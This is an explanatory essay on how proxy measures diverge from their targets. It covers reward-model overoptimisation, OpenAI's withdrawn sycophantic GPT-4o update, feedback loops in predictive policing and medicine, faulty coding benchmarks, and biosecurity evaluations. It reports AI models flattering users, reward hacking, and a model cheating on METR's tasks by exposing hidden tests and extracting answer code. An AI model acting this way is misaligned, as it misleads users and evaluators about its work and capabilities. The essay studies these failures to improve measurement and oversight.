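σ√(2 × min(K, log M))

where σ is the spread in true quality, K is the KL divergence from the base policy, and M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. More data raises it very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments over that range fit the formula well, although for the smallest proxy a curve based on log M itself fits almost equally well.

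Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, so neither set of experiments measures the gap between a gold model and what people want. Studies with a more direct measure of T have found overoptimisation too. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rises and then falls as n increases. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning. The model's proxy reward rose during training, and its answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

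The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

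OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up because a response agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

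Before the launch, most of the evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which the company describes as a proxy for usefulness. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody reported sycophancy as such. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company decided to launch the model based on the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

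The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These rewarded immediate approval, as the new training signal did, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the intended target was clear. Steven Adler, a former safety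 researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI was wrong to ignore its testers, because "slightly off" is vague and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel that way about updates that turn out fine. Still, the testers were the only people in the process likely to notice the flattery, since the offline tests didn't measure it and the users enjoyed it.

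OpenAI said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some volunteers try certain models before release;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI wrote this account itself within a week of the withdrawal. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

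### Is proxy failure inevitable?

John and colleagues believe that the Hanoi bounty, teaching to the test and reward hacking all have the same cause, and that any system that pursues a goal through a proxy runs the same risk. In their account, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. The agents can raise the proxy in several ways, some of which do nothing for the goal. Rewarding the proxy therefore creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal, even if nobody cheats on purpose. The regulator can be a government, a peahen that chooses a mate by his tail, or the brain's dopamine system.

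This argument combines two claims. The stronger one, that optimising P makes T worse, doesn't hold in general. T can rise throughout, and Neth needs Actual Balance to show that it must eventually fall below its starting point. The weaker claim, that P becomes a less accurate guide to T under optimisation, is true much more often. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Selecting the highest score likewise favours answers that the proxy overrates, even while the true quality of the selected answers is still improving.

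John and colleagues mostly defend the weaker claim. They count even a partial divergence as "failure", and they say that P diverges only when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. This makes their theory hard to refute, because whenever a proxy keeps working, they can say that something must be counterbalancing the pressure. For example, Google's team used its combined metric for six months and found no significant result in the wrong direction. Either the pressure was weak or something was counterbalancing it, and we can't tell which from the theory alone.

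The qualification is more useful in practice because it gives people a reason to find out what keeps a proxy in check before they change anything. At OpenAI, the primary reward signal did this, and the April update weakened it.

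## Which feedback loops distort a proxy, and which correct it?

A proxy can drift away from its target even if nobody tries to raise it. In a *distorting loop*, decisions based on the proxy change the data or behaviour that produce it. This happens without any deliberate effort. In a *correcting loop*, later or better evidence about the target reaches the people who use the proxy, which usually requires somebody to collect that evidence and pay for it.

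### Patrols that follow their own records

Some police departments use software to predict where crime will happen, then send officers there. The target is crime, but the software works from recorded incidents. Some of these come from residents who call the police, and others from officers on patrol. Officers notice crime only where they go, so a district with more patrols gets more records, and the software then recommends even more patrols.

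*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each day the department draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

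Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, two of the three balls are red, and A now gets 67 per cent of patrols. If the next crime turns up in A, its share rises to 75 per cent. The share eventually settles, but from this start every value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

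A longer history makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance in the old records. With r red and b black balls at the start, A's long-run share follows a beta distribution with an average of r/(r + b). In the researchers' data, the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most incidents had 609 and 379. Even if crime in the two were equal, the first district's share would settle close to 62 per cent, and further patrols would not bring it to 50 per cent.

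When crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B's fair share of patrols is about 52 per cent, but in the model it ends up with all of them. With districts this similar, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would typically need hundreds of billions of recorded crimes before B got even 90 per cent of patrols, so the initial imbalance is the more realistic worry. But Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, as old records drop out of real software. The first district's share of patrols approached 100 per cent within 1,000 days, although its share of crime was 56.7 per cent.

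Their correction is to discard records from a district in proportion to how often the police go there. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. Suppose district A gets 90 per cent of patrols, district B gets the rest, and both have a crime rate of 10 per cent. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol rate would have the same effect, much as importance weighting does for a sample of reviewed accounts.

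The correction works on the data alone, so a department could apply it to software it can't modify. Ensign and colleagues tested it in one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial system. The correction kept the split of patrols around the correct value, though still noisy, whereas the split varied wildly from run to run without it.

Residents' reports help too, because they don't depend on where the officer went. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reports and patrol records have equal weight, the paper's formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6 per cent, close to the fair share of 52.4. For the Oakland pair, it gives the first district about 60 per cent, compared with a fair share of 56.7. These figures assume that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues note that real reporting is noisy and varies by area, and that their correction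 may fail if patrols or residents miss more crime in one district than in the other.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The patrols in the urn model change the records but not the amount of crime. Predictions can also change the target itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic can also make itself wrong by attracting drivers to the road (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

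Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Repeated retraining can lead to a *performatively stable* point, where the model is the best available predictor of the data that result from using it. Further retraining then changes nothing, but the outcome may still be bad.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk of illness is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. Doctors treat patients more intensively the higher their risk score. Suppose that a score of 60 leads to full treatment and a lower score to proportionally less:

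true risk = 50 − 40 × (score / 60)

The first model gives the patient a score of 50, so doctors treat intensively and the risk falls to 16.7 per cent. A model retrained on patients like this one gives a score of 16.7, so doctors do much less and the risk rises to 38.9 per cent. The next two rounds produce risks of 24.1 and 34.0 per cent, and the score eventually settles at 30. Doctors then give half the full treatment, and the true risk is exactly 30 per cent. Comparing predictions with outcomes will show no error, although the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment. Half the treatment might be right if full treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, but the score would settle at 30 whether or not it did.

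Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches such a point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the example, each round shrinks the distance from 30 by a third. If the risk changed by more than one point for each point of score, the swings would grow instead. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this guarantee to many more situations, so more systems may settle where their own data can't expose a fault. Perdomo and colleagues show that under some conditions a stable model is also close to the most accurate one, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where it is the least accurate model available, once accuracy includes the effect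 of using each model.

Even the most accurate model can make the target worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, predicting the present data better, from *steering*, changing the data to make them easier to predict. For example, a bank could steer by charging interest that nobody can pay, which would make defaults almost perfectly predictable.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will survive six months, and reserves the treatment for patients with good prospects. People with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital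 now withholds it from the patients it would help. With invented numbers and 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | Model's c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model ranks patients more accurately than before.

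A feedback loop can also make a useful model look worse than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a model that predicts hospital readmission, where doctors can arrange follow-up appointments for patients at high risk. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without an appointment. If the appointments prevent 15 returns, only 25 of the 100 come back, and the model seems to raise more false alarms than it did in testing. A hospital that withdrew it for that reason would lose a model that was helping to prevent readmissions. Accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence for keeping or dropping a model unless the evaluator knows how people acted on its predictions.

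### Evidence from outside the loop

To correct a proxy, its users need evidence that was neither selected nor altered by decisions based on the proxy, or evidence whose distortion they can account for. The four usual sources of such evidence have different gaps.

| Source | What it can detect | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Growing disagreement between the proxy and a better measure, including among cases with low scores | Expert time, mostly on ordinary cases | What would have happened under a different decision |
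| Held-back group | Whether acting on the proxy improves the target | The group goes without any benefit for longer | Effects that appear after the group ends, or that reach both groups |
| Late outcomes matched to earlier scores | Predictions that turn out wrong | Little, if someone stored the scores | Recent faults, and outcomes that decisions prevented or hid |
| Reports from those affected | Harms that nobody thought to measure | Staff to read and investigate them | People who don't know, can't complain or have given up |

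An audit has to choose cases regardless of their scores. If reviewers look only at what the proxy flags, they repeat the mistake of sending patrols only where software predicts crime. A police department could audit its software by sending officers to randomly chosen districts on some days, though this would leave fewer officers for the districts where it expects more crime.

A held-back group is the most direct test of an action. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes one in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. Spotify wants to retain users, but retention takes months to measure, so a team might count how many songs users "like" instead. Better recommendations should increase likes because people have found music they want to hear again, but a bigger or animated "like" button also increases likes without improving the music. Schultzberg says he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20 per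 cent in an experiment and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved.

To catch this, Spotify often releases a change to 90 per cent of users after the experiment and keeps 10 per cent on the old version for several weeks. It can then compare the two groups on, for instance, retention at six weeks. With a million users and retention of about 60 per cent, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Schultzberg gives no data on how often the check has led Spotify to reverse a launch, and his account appears on a site that promotes Spotify's experimentation software. But the method doesn't depend on his account, because random assignment separates the effect of the change from whatever else happened in those weeks.

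Withholding a score from some people is harder to justify in medicine. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose it for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Some randomly chosen women would get no score, and their doctors would follow best practice without it. Developers would then train the next version on data from these women. They can't instead use data from patients who got a score but no aspirin, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated.

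Women in the group are more likely to go without aspirin they need. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the approach's total burden grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total burden rises only about 100-fold, so the burden per patient falls. The argument is therefore stronger for a national score than for one used in a single clinic.

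Matching late outcomes to earlier scores takes less work, if someone saved each score with its date and model version, but it can reveal errors only after the outcomes arrive. At Meta, about 300 experiments a year rely on an early prediction of revenue that takes more than 60 days to confirm. If the prediction became inaccurate, teams would make about 50 decisions before the first outcomes could reveal it. Darmon and colleagues report that established teams at Meta repeat their checks for new versions of a proxy or for continuous monitoring, and they advise other teams to keep the data systems they build for the first check.

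Reports can arrive within hours, but their number is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Ten complaints might come from the only ten people who had trouble, or from ten of the 10,000 who did. Reports are more useful for deciding what the next audit should look for.

### How small a drift can an audit detect?

Suppose that a classifier decides 1,000 cases a day. Reviewers check 400 random cases and disagree with it on 40, or 10 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

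1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points either way. If the true rate then rises from 10 to 11 per cent, reviewers should expect 44 disagreements in the next audit instead of 40. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so the drift would go unseen.

Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,500 cases. Comparing two audits is harder because both contain chance error. The team would need about 14,700 cases in each audit to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. With 400 in each, it would have the same chance only if the rate rose to about 17 per cent.

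Small groups are also easy to miss. A group that makes up 5 per cent of cases contributes about 20 to a sample of 400, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The team can review extra cases from the group, as long as it weights the group at 5 per cent in the overall figure.

Before choosing the size of an audit, the team should therefore decide how much drift would change its decisions. If it could accept an error rate of 11 per cent, it doesn't need to pay for 14,700 reviews to rule that rate out. But an audit of 400 reviews that finds "no significant change" shouldn't reassure it if that rate would do serious harm.

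### How often should people check?

Frequent checks cost more, while infrequent ones let a fault do damage for longer. If faults begin at random times, each one lasts for half the interval between checks on average before the next check. Let C be the cost of a check, p the chance per day that a fault begins, h the damage it does per day and I the interval in days. The average daily cost is then

C/I + p × h × I/2

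which is lowest when I = √(2C / (p × h)).

For example, suppose a check takes 400 reviews at £5 each, for a total of £2,000, and a serious fault happens about once a year and raises the error rate from 10 to 17 per cent. With 1,000 cases a day, the fault causes 70 extra errors a day, or £700 of damage if each costs £10. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 2,000 × 365 / 700), or about 46 days. Nobody will know the fault rate or the daily damage precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in those estimates. If the damage is four times as large, the interval should be half as long. The formula assumes that a check finds any fault present, which is roughly true for a jump to 17 per cent but false for a drift to 11.

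Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly audit has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent. Feng and colleagues recommend methods from industrial quality control, where engineers plot a statistic over time on a *control chart* and investigate when it crosses a limit, which they set to keep the risk of a false alarm low over the whole period. If the established error rate is 10 per cent and each audit covers 400 cases, a limit three standard errors above that rate is 14.5 per cent. This limit reduces the yearly risk of a false alarm to a few per cent, and if the true error rate rose to 17 per cent, about nine in ten audits would still cross it.

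Some events justify checking a proxy ahead of schedule. These include a new reward for improving the proxy and a change to the model, the population or the rules for recording data, as when Pennsylvania changed its rules on reporting child abuse. A sudden improvement in one metric while related ones stay flat is also suspicious. Schultzberg gives this warning about models that predict a customer's lifetime value from several early signals, because a team can raise the prediction by increasing just one of them.

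### When should people stop using a proxy?

An alarm is a reason to investigate, because the fault may be in the data feed or the reviewers may have changed their standards. But the team should stop using the proxy for the affected decisions if the error is large enough to change them and the team can't correct it, or if the checks have lapsed. The stopping condition in the proxy record should include a replacement, such as an older rule or human review. Otherwise people will keep using the proxy for lack of an alternative.

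Teams may keep using a flawed proxy. Schultzberg notes that companies often judge teams by quarterly metrics, so a team gets credit when the proxy rises and may have moved on to other work by the time the long-term results arrive. A condition for dropping the proxy is harder to argue away if it is written before anyone has a success to defend.

Neth suggests a rule, which he calls "chill optimization", for people who can't measure the target but can tell whether it is rising or falling. They optimise the best proxy they have until the target starts to fall, then stop, build a better proxy and begin again. This limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since the target may fall from the start.

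The rule works only if someone can see the fall. Neth acknowledges that this may be difficult when the target is complex or the effects are delayed. Even with a direct measure, a team that audits 400 cases a month won't notice a drop of one point. Something else may also have caused the fall, and a held-back group helps to check for that. If retention falls by 2 points both among users with the new feature and among those without it, the feature is probably not the cause. If it falls only among users with the feature, the team should stop.

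Documented cases of people retiring a proxy are harder to find than cases of a proxy failing. The teams at Meta rejected every candidate proxy before using any of them, and Allegheny County's score for repeat reports never came into wide use. Hanoi's officials did end their bounty on rat tails, and the people farming rats for the bounty released them. Withdrawing a proxy also changes behaviour, so people who have tied rewards to one need to ask what those who depend on the reward will do when it stops.

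## What do the proxies used to judge AI models leave out?

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of how well AI models write software, is one proxy that its users retired. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The target is how well a model solves real programming problems. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a resolved bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. The model receives the request and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The proxy is the share of tasks on which the patch passes every test.

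### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that gives the function another name will fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one.

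The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without knowing the answer, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent. The best model had already reached 80.9 per cent.

Some models already knew answers, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. Memorisation therefore inflated scores that faulty tests had lowered, and nobody knows the size of either error well enough to correct for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels the benchmark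 "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

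The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3 must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so without cheating, because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and a model may guess or remember a requirement that the task leaves out. The true share of broken tasks may also be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

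The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked for this problem in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would accept each one. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

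The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem.

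The maintainers' verdict is closer to the target than the tests are, but it is still an imperfect measure, since maintainers rejected a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted. The study also differed from normal work because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would usually revise the patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

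METR also had maintainers review a few patches that the tests had rejected. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 tasks, far below OpenAI's 59.4 per cent. A faulty test affects the score only when the patch is otherwise good, so the gap may exist because the older models in METR's study wrote bad patches for many of these tasks. If so, faulty tests matter more as models improve.

### How long a task can a model complete?

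METR is better known for its *time horizon*, which measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It then estimates how long a task would take a person if the model had a 50% chance of completing it.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, it revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

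| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

When a model cheats, nobody finds out whether it could have solved the task honestly, much as nobody knows the outcomes of reports that Allegheny County didn't investigate. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6, fails 6 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Leaving out the eight attempts gives 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, but this assumes the model would have done as well on those eight tasks as on the rest. Excluding cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

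The best way to count cheating depends on the decision. A company that wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, because it will not get the work it asked for. Someone who wants to know whether the model is dangerously capable has less reason to do so, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. By METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is 24 times as long, but that is far longer than any task in the test.

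METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using other evidence is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the scores and the trend are also proxies, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump.

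OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### More code, but how much more software?

Companies that pay for AI coding tools want more useful software, but they often measure how much more code their developers write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the two using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

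The paper's main finding is that AI tools together raised the number of commits by 180 per cent but the number of releases by only 30 per cent. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 180 per cent rise includes commits by autonomous agents, which work alone on a task and can't release software, so the researchers calculated no release effect for them. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. The table shows the effects of the other two kinds of tool separately, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer.

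| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Every stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, such as reviewing code, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified version of their model, let s be the output of a stage relative to its level before the tool arrived. If human effort stays the same, then

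s at the next stage = [0.75 × s⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so the stage needs code and effort in fairly fixed proportions. Autocomplete raises lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. Starting from that figure and applying the formula five times, each time to the previous result, gives increases of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent, close to the actual 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10. Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 per cent, because 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59. Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187 per cent, far above that limit, which suggests that they do some of the later work too.

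The researchers chose the two numbers in the model to match those same five increases, so the good fit for autocomplete is less impressive than it looks. They call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

Releases are an imperfect measure of useful software. Demirer and colleagues calculate each developer's increase relative to their own earlier releases, so they had to drop anyone who hadn't released anything in the weeks before adopting the tool. That excluded most developers, including anyone AI helped to publish a first program. A count of releases also misses improvements in what each release contains, so a team that publishes a new version every month will show no increase, however much better each version becomes.

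The average also omits a difference between tools. Releases rose by 29 per cent among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may attract more skilled developers, and the study can't separate these explanations.

For a measure closer to the target, the researchers looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Perhaps many of the extra apps are poor, or perhaps people need longer to find good ones. The marketplaces also omit software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. I trust the finding that commits overstate the gain in finished software much more than the estimate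 that the gain is 30 per cent.

### What a model knows and what a novice can do with it

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is unusual in having "proxy" in its name. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which are meant to indicate how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Testing that directly would be dangerous, as would publishing questions about it, so the questions cover related knowledge and leave out the most sensitive material.

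Li and colleagues' paper contains much of what a proxy record needs. They say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score doesn't show a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They recommend using the benchmark's chemistry questions to measure knowledge, but are less sure that developers should use them to remove that knowledge from models, because the loss of useful knowledge might outweigh the benefit.

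The researchers also tested whether the public questions were a good proxy for 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models each scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the private ones, but because both sets are multiple-choice, it gives no evidence about what people could do with the answers.

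A laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

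Four people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without access. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial is therefore not proof that AI doesn't help novices.

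Completion is also a crude measure of progress. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the people with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers designed a combined analysis of all five tasks. It estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with none.

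The trial also omits parts of the target. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Its models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Still, the trial supports Li and colleagues' caution about high scores, because the models did very well on written biology tests but most of the novices who used them couldn't complete the work.

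### Proxy tasks in alignment research

AI safety researchers often can't measure their target. Those who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, hope their methods will eventually reveal whether a much more powerful system is deceiving people, but they can't test those methods on systems that don't exist yet. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such researchers should work on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the eventual goal and can be measured today. Without a proxy task, researchers can spend years on explanations that sound convincing and never learn that those explanations are wrong.

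One objection is that researchers may not notice when a task no longer serves its goal. WMDP illustrates how this could happen. It is partly meant as a task for people developing *unlearning*, or ways to remove knowledge from a model. Their goal is a model that can't help an attacker but is otherwise as useful as before, while the task is only to lower the model's WMDP score.

Li and colleagues tried four methods on Zephyr-7B, a small model. Their own method, CUT, changes the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects to resemble that of a novice. It lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. An older method, LLMU, would have looked like a small success on the WMDP score alone, because it lowered that score to 59.5 per cent. But the model's score on a test of conversation also fell, from 7.33 to 1.00.

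Even CUT did damage that an average score could hide. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, from 58.5 to 57.0, but its scores on two small parts of that test, introductory virology and computer security, fell sharply. Doctors and security staff need knowledge of these subjects.

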